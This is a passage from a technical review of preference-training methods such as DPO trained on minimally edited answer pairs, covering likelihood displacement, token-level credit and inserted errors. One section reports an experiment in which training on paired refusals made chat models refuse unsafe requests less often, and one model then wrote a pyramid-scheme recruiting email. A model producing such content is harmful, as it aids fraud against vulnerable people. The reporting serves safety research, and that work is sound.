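Methods that use a model's own errors have since achieved much lower error rates. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, compare methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which invents objects in 51.3% of its answers on a similar test. HALVA and POVID, which insert errors, reduced the rate to 41.3% and 31.6%. SENTINEL and Nam and Jeong's own method, which choose both answers from the model's own samples, reduced it to 5.3% and 4.0%. Nam and Jeong attribute the weakness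 of edited pairs to text that the model wouldn't have written. But the methods also differ in their data and in who judges the answers. Editing in general can't be the problem, because the rewriting method of Xiao and colleagues, which repairs the model's own errors, reached 5.0% on the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Deliberate flaws in code

In programs, as in arithmetic, one wrong token can matter a great deal. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 programs, each with a specified security flaw, and then a nearly identical repaired version of each. It first trained several small models to write the secure version along with an explanation of the flaw, then trained them on the pairs with different losses. One was SimPO, the length-normalized loss with no reference model. A masked version of SimPO counts only the tokens where the two programs differ,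 and the full method adds a likelihood term on the rest of the secure program.

The results for StarCoder2-7B show how often its programs had a security flaw and how often they passed a general coding test.

| Training | Insecure programs (%) | Coding problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Imitating secure programs | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 31.8 | 38.4 |
| Imitation, then SimPO | 32.0 | 38.3 |
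| Imitation, then masked SimPO | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| Imitation, then masked SimPO with likelihood term | 11.4 | 38.9 |

With DPO and plain SimPO, the flawed programs added nothing to what the model had learned from imitation. With the mask, training on the same pairs cut the share of insecure programs by about two thirds. Among experiments that use rejected answers, this is the clearest support for the view that the loss must single out the relevant tokens. But when the mask was used without the likelihood term, the model solved far fewer coding problems, and part of its apparent security gain may be false, because the checking tools can accept incoherent code as secure.

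*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* argues that the mask helps because a loss over all tokens weakens the signal from the few that matter. The formula doesn't quite support this. The masked loss still divides by the length of the whole answer, so at a given margin an edited token has the same coefficient as in SimPO. However, the mask stops shared text from contributing to the margin. SimPO's gradient stays large until the margin reaches a target, which is 108 nats for a 200-token program under the published settings. With the mask, the few edited tokens must supply that entire margin. This could explain both the large drop in insecure programs and the damage to general coding ability.

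The likelihood term didn't prevent this damage in every model. For Mistral-7B, the full method lowered the share of insecure programs from 27.4% after imitation to 14.7%, but the share of coding problems solved also fell, from 37.1% to 28.7%.

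## Whether closeness makes the good answer less likely

Xu and colleagues added a likelihood term to RISE because they feared that DPO would make the correct step less probable. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had linked this risk to a small edit distance between the preferred and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues accept that link in the controlled settings where Pal and colleagues showed it, but dispute that edit distance predicts the drop in probability in general.

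The question is hard to answer partly because "close" has several meanings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute likelihood displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity differently. Two answers can be similar in their words, their meaning, or the hidden states they produce in the model.

Closeness in wording can't be the whole cause. *DPO-Shift*, which attributes the effect to similarity in meaning, includes an example pair in which both answers are "Female." Identical answers have identical gradients, so training on this pair with DPO doesn't directly change their probability. The effect therefore can't keep growing as the edit shrinks. Displacement also occurs without edited pairs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on 92,900 ordinary pairs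 of summaries, and after one pass a significant portion of the chosen summaries had lost a great deal of probability.

### Edit distance against hidden states

Razin and colleagues tested whether small edit distances cause displacement. They ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance relative to length and took five groups of 512 pairs, from the closest to the most different. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on each group separately. The chosen answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few falls were minor, so the closest group did not show the large fall expected if small edit distances caused displacement. The inner product of the two answers' final hidden states predicted displacement no better.

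What did predict the fall was their own measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means greater similarity. When the researchers formed the groups by CHES score instead, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by the drop in the chosen answers' probability, for all three models. Chosen answers became much less likely in the highest-scoring groups, while those in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with the IPO loss.

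None of these pairs were made by deliberately editing a response. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, even the closest sixth of UltraFeedback pairs had an average relative edit distance of 0.57, so the closest tenth in this test probably still differed in much of their text. The test shows that edit distance is a poor guide among pairs that are all fairly different, but it is weak evidence about minimal edits such as changing 48 to 46.

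CHES also depends heavily on length, as Razin and colleagues point out. Nearly all the inner products between hidden states are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that every inner product had the same value $c$. The score would reduce to

$$c\,|y^+|\,\big(|y^-|-|y^+|\big)$$

where the bars denote length in tokens. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B has a chosen answer of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425. One of the lowest-scoring has 508 and 16. The difference in length might therefore have predicted the falls nearly as well, but it wasn't among the measures they compared. A longer rejected answer will often have a longer gradient too, which is the condition for a fall that Yuan and colleagues derive.

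### CHES and the pens example

The two answers in a minimally edited pair usually have about the same length, so that part of the score disappears. If the edit replaces one token, the hidden states up to and including the one that predicts the edited token are identical in both answers. Write $D$ for the sum of the changes in the later hidden states, rejected minus chosen. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,D\rangle$$

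If the edit falls on the last token, $D$ is zero and so is the score, whatever the edit was. Scores for ordinary pairs range from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a near-identical pair could easily rank in the middle.

CHES also leaves out details that matter more for edited pairs than for ordinary ones. Razin and colleagues derive it from a fuller expression that multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which compares the model's prediction errors at two positions. In their data, a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so they set all of them to 1.

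In the earlier three-token example, the coefficient for the shared suffix token is 0.06 between the two answers and 0.015 within the chosen answer. Because the first is four times the second, the token becomes less likely once more than a quarter of the push from the wrong context carries over. CHES sets both coefficients to 1, so this position would raise its score only if more than 100% of the push carried over. At the edited token, the true coefficients are −0.42 and 0.38, which together produce the gain of 0.8, but in CHES they cancel because both are set to 1. The score could therefore miss both the gain at the edit and the losses after it, even if it works well on ordinary data. Keeping the true coefficients would avoid this but make the calculation longer.

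### Why one-token answers rise in one paper and fall in another

The closest possible pair of different answers is two single tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that training must make the chosen token more likely if the hidden state $h$ is frozen and $M$ tokens start out equally likely, because the gradients of the two tokens' log-probabilities then have a negative inner product, $-\|h\|^2/M$.

When Razin and colleagues let the hidden state change during training, the chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96. Each figure is the largest drop between any two of the 100 training steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

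| Model | Chosen, rejected | Probability of chosen token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

The two results don't conflict, and Razin and colleagues also prove a stronger version of the positive one. With a fixed hidden state and a single one-token pair, the chosen token never loses probability, whatever the starting probabilities. They use this result to argue against Ren and Sutherland's suggested explanation, that lowering a rejected token's probability squeezes probability toward tokens that are already likely. This squeeze does occur, but with a fixed hidden state the upward push on the chosen token outweighs it.

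If the hidden state can move, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$(1-p^++p^-)\,\|h\|^2+\langle W^+-\bar W,\;W^+-W^-\rangle$$

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, $W^+$ and $W^-$ are their output vectors, and $\bar W$ is the average output vector of all tokens, weighted by probability. The first term comes from training the output layer, and the second comes from moving the hidden state. Only the second term can be negative.

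The earlier choice between "No" and "Never" illustrates both terms. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 3) for "No", (0, 4) for "Never" and (2, −1) for "Yes". Moving the hidden state along "No" minus "Never", (1, −1), changes the logit of "No" by 1 − 3 = −2, that of "Never" by −4, and that of "Yes" by 2 + 1 = 3. The logit of "No" rises by 2 relative to that of "Never", as the loss is designed to achieve, but the logit of "Yes" gains the most.

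If the hidden state starts at (1, 0.3), the model gives "No" a probability of 0.43, "Yes" 0.35 and "Never" 0.21. The log-probabilities then change in these proportions:

| Token | From moving the hidden state | From training the output layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1.34 | +0.85 | −0.49 |
| Never | −3.34 | −1.33 | −4.67 |
| Yes | +3.66 | −0.24 | +3.42 |

"No" starts as the most likely answer and loses probability to its opposite. With these output vectors, "No" would gain probability if the squared length of the hidden state were above 5 instead of 1.09, because the output layer's term would then always be larger.

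The geometry seems to explain which words gain probability better than how much probability moves. For Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors of "No" and "Never" is almost entirely at right angles to the vector of "No" (a length of 3.14, against 0.16 along it). This split is the most lopsided of the six cases, and words such as "Yeah" did gain probability, but "No" fell by only 0.21, the smallest drop of the six.

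Most of the drops also start from a peak that training had produced, which makes them less alarming. In four of the six cases, the chosen token was still more probable after 100 steps than before DPO began. The exceptions were "No" over "Never" in OLMo-1B and "Yes" over "No" in Llama-3-8B. Even in OLMo-1B, the swing to the opposite answer was brief. After 5 steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. By step 25, it was no longer among the tokens that gained the most, and lowercase "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90.

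A real dataset has many prompts, and training on one pair can affect another. Razin and colleagues also show that, for one-token answers, a second pair usually lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen token if it rejects that same token. Even if it rejects a different token, it can have this effect when its own chosen token is more likely than its rejected one in the first pair's context. These effects should rarely matter for edited sums, since 48 and 46 are both improbable answers to most other problems. Conflicts are hard to avoid with a small set of labels, as in the JSON records of Fodeh and colleagues, because nearly every label will be right in some records and wrong in others.

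### When the lost probability does harm

Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well despite it. They looked for harm in safety training, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is acceptable.

The experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

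The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but they refused less often afterward. Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. In one training pair, both answers declined to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, and both ended by offering other help. After training, the model wrote the email. Refusal rates dropped similarly on unsafe prompts that the researchers had kept out of training.

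This resembles the preference for "No" over "Never", but with whole sentences instead of single words. It is the best evidence that similar pairs can do real damage. But the two refusals were separate attempts at the same prompt, so they were similar in meaning but not necessarily in wording. The label in such a pair also has nothing to do with refusing, whereas the label in a pair that differs by one inserted error concerns exactly what training is meant to teach.

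Mathematics leaves less room for harmless displacement, because few answers are correct. Razin and colleagues' claim that almost any displacement there is catastrophic seems too strong, though they cite several studies in which DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning. A model can become less likely to write one correct solution and more likely to write another, with different wording or steps. The chosen solution's probability falls whether the model shifts towards correct or incorrect solutions, but sampling new solutions and checking them can show which has happened.

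### Removing similar pairs or anchoring the loss

Two remedies are to drop the similar pairs and to add a likelihood term. Razin and colleagues compared them on the refusal task. They filtered the pairs by CHES score, dividing each sum of hidden states by the answer's length to avoid selecting pairs by length, and kept the 5% with the lowest scores. They also trained on a separate set of pairs in which people had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal. The table gives the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability, in nats.

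| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The most informative result is in the third row, where training on the filtered pairs made Llama about a trillion times less likely to write its chosen refusals, yet it refused more often. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. The likelihood term kept the chosen answers probable but improved behaviour less. The probability of the chosen answers is therefore a poor measure of harm.

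It is less clear that the filter worked by removing similarity. Most of the pairs it discarded had two answers of the same type, so it mainly kept pairs whose labels were about refusing. Those could be selected by label, without looking at hidden states. The filter also left fewer than 20 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so the model had far less training and so less chance to go wrong. A random sample of the same size would be a useful control. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again.

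On ordinary data, it may not be worth using either remedy. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies with plain DPO, using Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| DPO | 9.4 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.1 |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.2 |
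| Cal-DPO, another loss meant to prevent the fall | 4.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 4.3 |

Every remedy for displacement did worse than DPO with no remedy, and the losses that keep the chosen answer's probability from falling did worst. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since Pang and colleagues trained the alternatives themselves but used a DPO model released by another project. Cho and colleagues found on a different benchmark that anchors helped slightly. At the least, displacement on this dataset doesn't seem to do enough harm to justify a strong remedy.

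Pang and colleagues blame displacement for DPO's poor results on "difficult" pairs, whose two answers have nearly equal ratings. They suggest that such answers are nearly identical and give unstable gradients. But when they measured distance with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, answers with closer ratings tended to be further apart. They attribute this to the limits of the embedding model. A simpler reading is that similar quality and similar text are separate properties, and that similar quality causes the poor results. A minimally edited pair can still have a large gap in quality.

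Adding a likelihood term to the loss can keep the chosen answer from becoming less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines such a term with a length-normalized version of DPO. The chosen answers' reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2. Without a run that omits the term, we can't tell whether the chosen answers' reward would have fallen too.

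### Evidence from edited pairs

Almost none of this work used minimal edits. The closest to a direct test is still the GPT-2 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which the chosen label became more likely when it stood alone and less likely when shared words followed it. The two answers differed by one word in every format, so edit distance can't explain the contrast. The formats differed in how much shared text followed the edit.

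Two results from larger models suggest that the danger is modest. Removing RISE's likelihood term lowered accuracy by half a point or less, although RISE compares single steps, which already removes most of the shared suffix. The probabilities of chosen and rejected answers changed in much the same way on CLAIR's revisions as on the Stronger Preferred pairs, but the pairs in one set are only somewhat closer than those in the other.

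Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) used much smaller edits in *Projected Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on problems the model had failed in all 16 attempts. A stronger model made the smallest change that turned a failed attempt into a correct answer, and a DPO loss compared only the tokens the edit had changed. Each round used new corrections of the model's latest mistakes. With correctness held fixed, larger edits steadily worsened the balance between learning the new problems and keeping old skills. Their measure of retained skill was 0.916 with minimal corrections and 0.744 with reference solutions written independently of the model's attempt.

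On that evidence, closeness is an advantage. But the loss that Deshmukh and colleagues use leaves out the shared suffix, and a second term trains the model on its own correct answers. Their method therefore avoids the mechanism that Yuan and colleagues describe and adds further protection. Their results show that close pairs can be safe with a suitable loss, which neither side disputes.

Another account of displacement does not directly involve closeness. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises an answer's probability when its true win rate is higher than the win rate implied by the model being trained. By that rule, a correct answer should become more likely when its only rival is a damaged copy, because it always wins. But the rule treats each answer as a unit, whereas the suffix problem arises because answers share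 tokens and parameters.

### What a decisive test would vary

A good test would keep the chosen answers fixed and change only the rejected ones. In the pens example, the editor could change either the final total from 43 to 41 or the earlier product from 48 to 46, leaving everything else the same. Each edit changes one token. If edit distance makes the chosen answer less likely, its probability should fall by about the same amount with either edit. If the shared suffix is the cause, only the early edit should lower the probability, and the drop should grow with the number of later words that depend on the product.

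A third version would change the product and recompute the total to match. A fourth would reword the whole solution but keep the same mistake, which increases the edit distance without changing the gap in correctness. Training on each version with both responses cut off right after the first difference would show how much of any drop in the good answer's probability comes from the text after that point.

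The researchers should also vary who writes the correct answer, because the suffix effect can reverse when an editor repairs the model's mistake and leaves the rest unchanged. They should compare the versions at the same margin, not after the same number of steps, since some pairs are easier to separate than others. For each version, they would record the change in log-probability separately for the prefix, the edited token and the suffix, and check whether CHES, with and without its coefficients, predicts the total change. They would also need to sample new solutions from each trained model to see whether the lost probability went to other correct answers or to wrong ones.

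## Whether the edited tokens decide the outcome

Training on a minimally edited pair can leave the shared text unharmed and still target the wrong words. The case for minimal edits depends on the edited tokens being the ones that made the answer better or worse. "The tokens that matter" can mean those where the two answers differ, those where a reader can first see the mistake, or those where the model made the choice that led to it, and these can be in quite different parts of an answer.

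### One solution, three places

Suppose the problem is "A shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" The right answer is 50 dollars, since 20% off 50 dollars is 40 dollars. A model writes the solution below, and an editor who checks only the last line changes 48 to 50.

| Line | The model's solution | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start from the **sale** price, 40 dollars. | The model chooses its approach |
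| 2 | 20% of 40 is 8. | True |
| 3 | So the discount was **8** dollars. | The mistake becomes visible |
| 4 | 40 + 8 = 48. | True |
| 5 | The shirt used to cost **48** dollars. | The editor writes 50 |

Line 1 contains no error, since one can start from the sale price, divide it by 0.8 and get 50. But suppose this model nearly always goes on to take 20% of 40 once it has written "sale", while it usually sets up the right equation after "Start from the old price". Then the word "sale" decided the outcome two lines before the first error.

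This pair gives DPO no training signal on that word, because the two responses are identical up to the edit and their shared prefix cancels in the gradient. Instead, the pair trains the model to write 50 straight after working out 48, which gives a correct answer but teaches the bad habit of contradicting its own working. A more careful editor would rewrite the solution from line 3, which would train the model to recover from a bad start. Only an editor who knew how this model tends to continue would change line 1.

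In real solutions, a visible failure also may not be what decides the outcome. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find the values of an arithmetic expression under different placements of parentheses. The model listed only six placements, then wrote a Python program that evaluated them correctly. The program returned two values instead of four, so the mistake showed up in the output, but the model had made it earlier, when it listed the placements. In another solution, Python raised an error twice, but the final answer was still right because the model had already derived it by algebra.

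Two answers can differ at tokens that don't affect whether either is correct. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) argues that DPO raises token probabilities precisely where two answers differ, and equates those positions with the pivotal steps of the reasoning. But both answers in its training pairs reach the right result, and the chosen one is a synthesized shorter version, so the points where they diverge can't be what separates right from wrong. The update also affects later tokens that match, because their contexts differ.

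### Finding the decisive token by sampling

One way to find the decisive token is to cut a solution off after each token, let the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) did this for wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, with 64 continuations per token. It calls a token critical if it is the first one after which all 64 continuations fail and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In one example the critical token is "owed", and the model succeeds far more often if it writes "paid" instead.

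All 100 wrong solutions taken from MATH contained a critical token, as did 99 of 100 from GSM8K. The definition of a critical token almost guarantees this result. Once a model has written a wrong final answer, hardly any continuation can be right, so a token near the end will qualify if no earlier one does.

The positions are more informative. Lin and colleagues compared each critical token with the token that people had marked as the error.

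| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| At the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| After the marked error | 32 | 31 |

Even when the error was a plain miscalculation, the two tokens differed in 57% of cases on GSM8K and 80% on MATH. Only 45 of the critical tokens in the GSM8K solutions were numbers or operators, and the rest were words and punctuation.

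If the critical token comes before the error, as "sale" does, correcting the visible mistake leaves the earlier choice that led to it unchanged. If the critical token comes after the error, the model could still have recovered, so the mistake alone didn't make the solution fail. An error that an editor inserts may also not be enough to make a solution fail.

Some of the mismatch is surely noise. If the true success rate after a token is 4.6%, all 64 continuations will fail about one time in 20. People also disagree about which span is at fault, as CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators did. And the counts don't distinguish a gap of one token from a gap of three lines.

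Lin and colleagues also made the model pick a different token in place of the critical one. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and for more than 90% of the problems at least one of 64 attempts did. However, the baseline success rate of zero follows from the definition of a critical token. The test also has no control in which the model must avoid some other token, so part of the gain may come from returning to a point where the model could still solve the problem.

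### Training on critical tokens

Sampling is too expensive for a whole training set. It took about 581,000 generated tokens per GSM8K solution and 7.6 million per MATH solution. For training, Lin and colleagues therefore used a cheaper estimate. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, and scored each token of a rejected answer by

$$\log s_t=2\log P^+(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P^-(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log Z$$

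where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the two copies' probabilities and $Z$ rescales the scores so that they sum to one over the vocabulary. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong solutions. Their loss, cDPO, multiplies each rejected token's log-ratio by $1-s_t$ and leaves the chosen answer alone. The table gives average accuracy over three models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) |
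|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

Most of cDPO's lead over DPO probably comes from anchoring. A token to which both copies give a probability near 1 has a score close to 1, so its weight is close to zero in the rejected answer, but it keeps its full weight in the chosen answer. The loss therefore trains the model partly to imitate the chosen answer, much as GAW-PO does. The likelihood term, which doesn't select any tokens, gains 4.9 of cDPO's 6.7 points over DPO on GSM8K and 2.9 of its 4.0 on MATH. The rest may come from better token choice or from cDPO's learning rate, which was twice that of the other methods.

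### Pairs that differ in one pivotal token

Developers can build a preference pair around the decisive token instead of weighting tokens in existing answers. Microsoft did this for its phi-4 model with a method called pivotal token search, described in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The search uses sampled continuations to estimate the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the chance changes by more than a threshold, the search splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part until it reaches single tokens. In the resulting pair, the context is the prompt and everything before the pivotal token, the chosen answer is one token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected answer is one token that lowers it.

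This is a minimally edited pair without a suffix, so it avoids the main cause of displacement in Yuan and colleagues' analysis. The location of the edit comes from outcomes instead of an editor's judgment, which can make a large difference. One pivotal choice was between cross-multiplying an equation and multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, so an annotator looking for errors would have no reason to mark either, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied.

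A low probability doesn't make a token pivotal either. The report follows GPT-4o's solution to a competition problem that the model solved 31% of the time. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success likely, while many less probable tokens had little effect. A later token with a probability of 0.12 then lowered the chance of success. If this solution were the chosen answer in an ordinary pair, DPO would strongly raise the probability of that harmful token because it was improbable.

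Microsoft trained phi-4 on about 250,000 pairs of this kind, then on about 850,000 pairs of whole answers with GPT-4o as the judge. It also tested each stage without the other.

| Training | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.1 | 47.3 | 79.5 | 56.7 |
| Single-token pairs only | 80.5 | 53.6 | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| Whole-answer pairs only | 77.6 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
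| Both | 80.4 | 56.1 | 82.6 | 75.4 |

The single-token pairs account for nearly all of the gain in mathematics, although there were fewer than a third as many of them. This is good evidence that a model can learn from pairs differing in one token, at least when the token is well chosen. The evidence that the token's location helped is weaker, because the single-token pairs relied on checked answers while the whole-answer pairs relied on a judge's opinion, and the prompts differed too. A run with single-token pairs from unimportant positions would test whether the location matters.

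### Credit from branches

Wang and colleagues use continuations of a shared prefix in reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems and gets a reward only for the final result. For each problem, the model writes six complete solutions, then up to ten more by branching off from these where it was uncertain what to write next. Solutions with exactly the same prefix form a group, and the standard deviation of their rewards measures how much the outcome still depended on what came after the branching point. If the rewards vary a lot, the text after that point gets a larger update.

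This doesn't quite identify a decisive token. Write $R$ for the reward, $p$ for the prefix and $Y$ for the next token. The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R\mid p)=\mathrm{Var}_Y\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid p,Y]\big)+\mathbb{E}_Y\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid p,Y)\big]$$

The part of the variance in $R$ that comes from the next token is $\mathrm{Var}_Y(\mathbb{E}[R\mid p,Y])$, and the rest comes from later tokens. If the model succeeds half the time whatever it writes next, the total variance is 0.25, but none of it comes from the next token. If "sale" always leads to failure and "old" always to success, and the model picks each half the time, all of the variance comes from the next token. Wang and colleagues' method uses the total variance, so it can detect that something after the branching point affects the outcome, but not which tokens do.

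Removing this credit lowered the average over five mathematics benchmarks by 3.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.9 for Qwen3-4B. However, for both models, about 90% of the drop comes from solving four fewer of the 60 problems in two small benchmarks, which have 30 problems each. A large effect is also surprising because, with the published settings, the credit can change the size of an update by at most 10%.

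### Shuffling and averaging the credit

The most direct test of whether location matters dates from September 2026, and it used no edited pairs. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles that ask for words to be grouped into anagrams. The model writes a solution. If it is wrong, a frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each of its tokens twice, once with a correct solution in the prompt and once with an incorrect one. The credit for a token is

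$$A_t=\tfrac12\log\frac{p^+(y_t)}{p^-(y_t)}$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are those two probabilities. Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

Baumann and colleagues then randomly shuffled the credits among the tokens of each answer, a control that GAW-PO's experiments lacked. After 50 training steps, accuracy on the training puzzles was 62.2% with shuffled credits and 85.5% when each credit stayed with its own token.

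They also averaged the credits over windows of neighbouring tokens. With windows of ten tokens, the model learned only slightly more slowly and reached similar accuracy. Larger windows did progressively worse, and a single average for the whole answer produced no improvement. The single average failed partly because positive and negative credits mostly cancel, leaving it close to zero. Shuffling doesn't have this problem, so it is the better test.

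Longer reasoning may itself solve more puzzles, and by the end of training the model with correctly placed credit wrote answers of 12,200 tokens, against 6,100 with shuffled credit. But the ten-token windows gave similar accuracy with shorter answers, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy.

The averaging result suggests that credit only has to land within about ten tokens of the right place. If that holds for edited pairs, an edited span doesn't have to include the decisive token, and annotators' disagreements about where a faulty phrase begins may do little harm. But an edit on the wrong line can fall outside that range. In the shirt example, the edited number comes about 30 tokens after "sale".

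The shuffling result is harder to apply to edited pairs. It shows that those particular credits carried information about location, but an edit may not. Every token in a wrong answer received its own positive or negative credit, whereas an edited pair marks one place, chosen by an editor. Researchers could run a similar test on edited pairs by taking the same solutions, making edits of equal size at pivotal tokens and at other positions, and cutting both answers off after the edit.

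The size of a token's probability shift may also be an unreliable guide to how much credit it deserves. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, recomputed the token probabilities of 400 solutions under two extreme prompts, one describing the solution as brilliant and correct and the other as terrible and wrong. Only 8–10% of tokens shifted noticeably under both prompts, and 91–96% of those moved in the same direction. The largest shifts were mostly on words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly moved.

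A token's probability can therefore change a lot with a prompt about correctness even if the token didn't make the answer right or wrong. Baumann and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities under one prompt from those under the other, which removes the effect the prompts share. This may be why their credits work. Digits can matter even though their probabilities shift little, because after "4 × 12 =", a capable model gives 48 a probability close to 1 under either prompt.

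### Errors the model would never make

A model may learn little from even a well-placed edit if it would almost never make the inserted error. Suppose an edit replaces 48 with 46 after "4 × 12 =", where the model gives 48 a probability of 0.999 and 46 a probability of 0.0001. DPO's first step changes their log-probabilities in proportion to +0.0011 and −1.9989, so nearly all of the increase in the margin comes from making a very rare error rarer. Eliminating that error would fix at most one attempt in 10,000, compared with up to one in five if the model had given 46 a probability of 0.2.

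DPO's gradient on the two logits is equally large in both cases. Any larger benefit from training on the improbable error must come from reducing other mistakes.

Yang and colleagues support the objection by comparing published methods on AMBER, the benchmark of image descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented something in 34.7% of its answers. Two methods that insert errors, POVID and HALVA, lowered this only to 34.3% and 32.2%, while RLAIF-V, which takes both answers from the model itself, lowered it to 16.2%. But HA-DPO, which corrects the model's own errors, did not lower the rate, scoring 35.6%. Results for the same method also vary between papers. On Object HalBench, Yang and colleagues measured a drop of 5 points for POVID, while Nam and Jeong report a drop of nearly 20 points on a similar test.

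Yang and colleagues' own experiment has better controls, but it concerns corrections rather than inserted errors. GPT-4V minimally revised the model's answers, and the revised versions were used as the chosen answers. Plain DPO hardly changed the probability of 200 heavily revised answers. Yang and colleagues then added some extra terms to the DPO loss and compared training with and without prior fine-tuning on the revised answers and on reference answers. The table shows the percentage of AMBER answers with invented content.

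| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO needs the chosen answers to be on-policy. For the 7B model, however, the two separate improvements of 11.5 and 12.1 points add up to about the combined improvement of 23.1, as expected if each stage helped independently. Only the 13B result suggests that fine-tuning made DPO more effective, since DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points on its own and by 8.6 after fine-tuning.

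*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* provides the best measurements of how closely inserted errors match real ones. It used a program designed to imitate the mistakes that small models make in multiplication. For 100 real mistakes from each of three models, the program generated 10,000 errors per mistake at the same step. The exact mistake appeared among them in 95–99% of cases. For Qwen2.5, the program gave the exact mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of cases.

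Even so, models that had learned to notice inserted errors often missed natural ones, which came from a copy of the same model trained without inserted errors. In multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. On sudoku, where the researchers used a different error program, Qwen2.5 noticed 94% of inserted errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 noticed 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the inserted ones.

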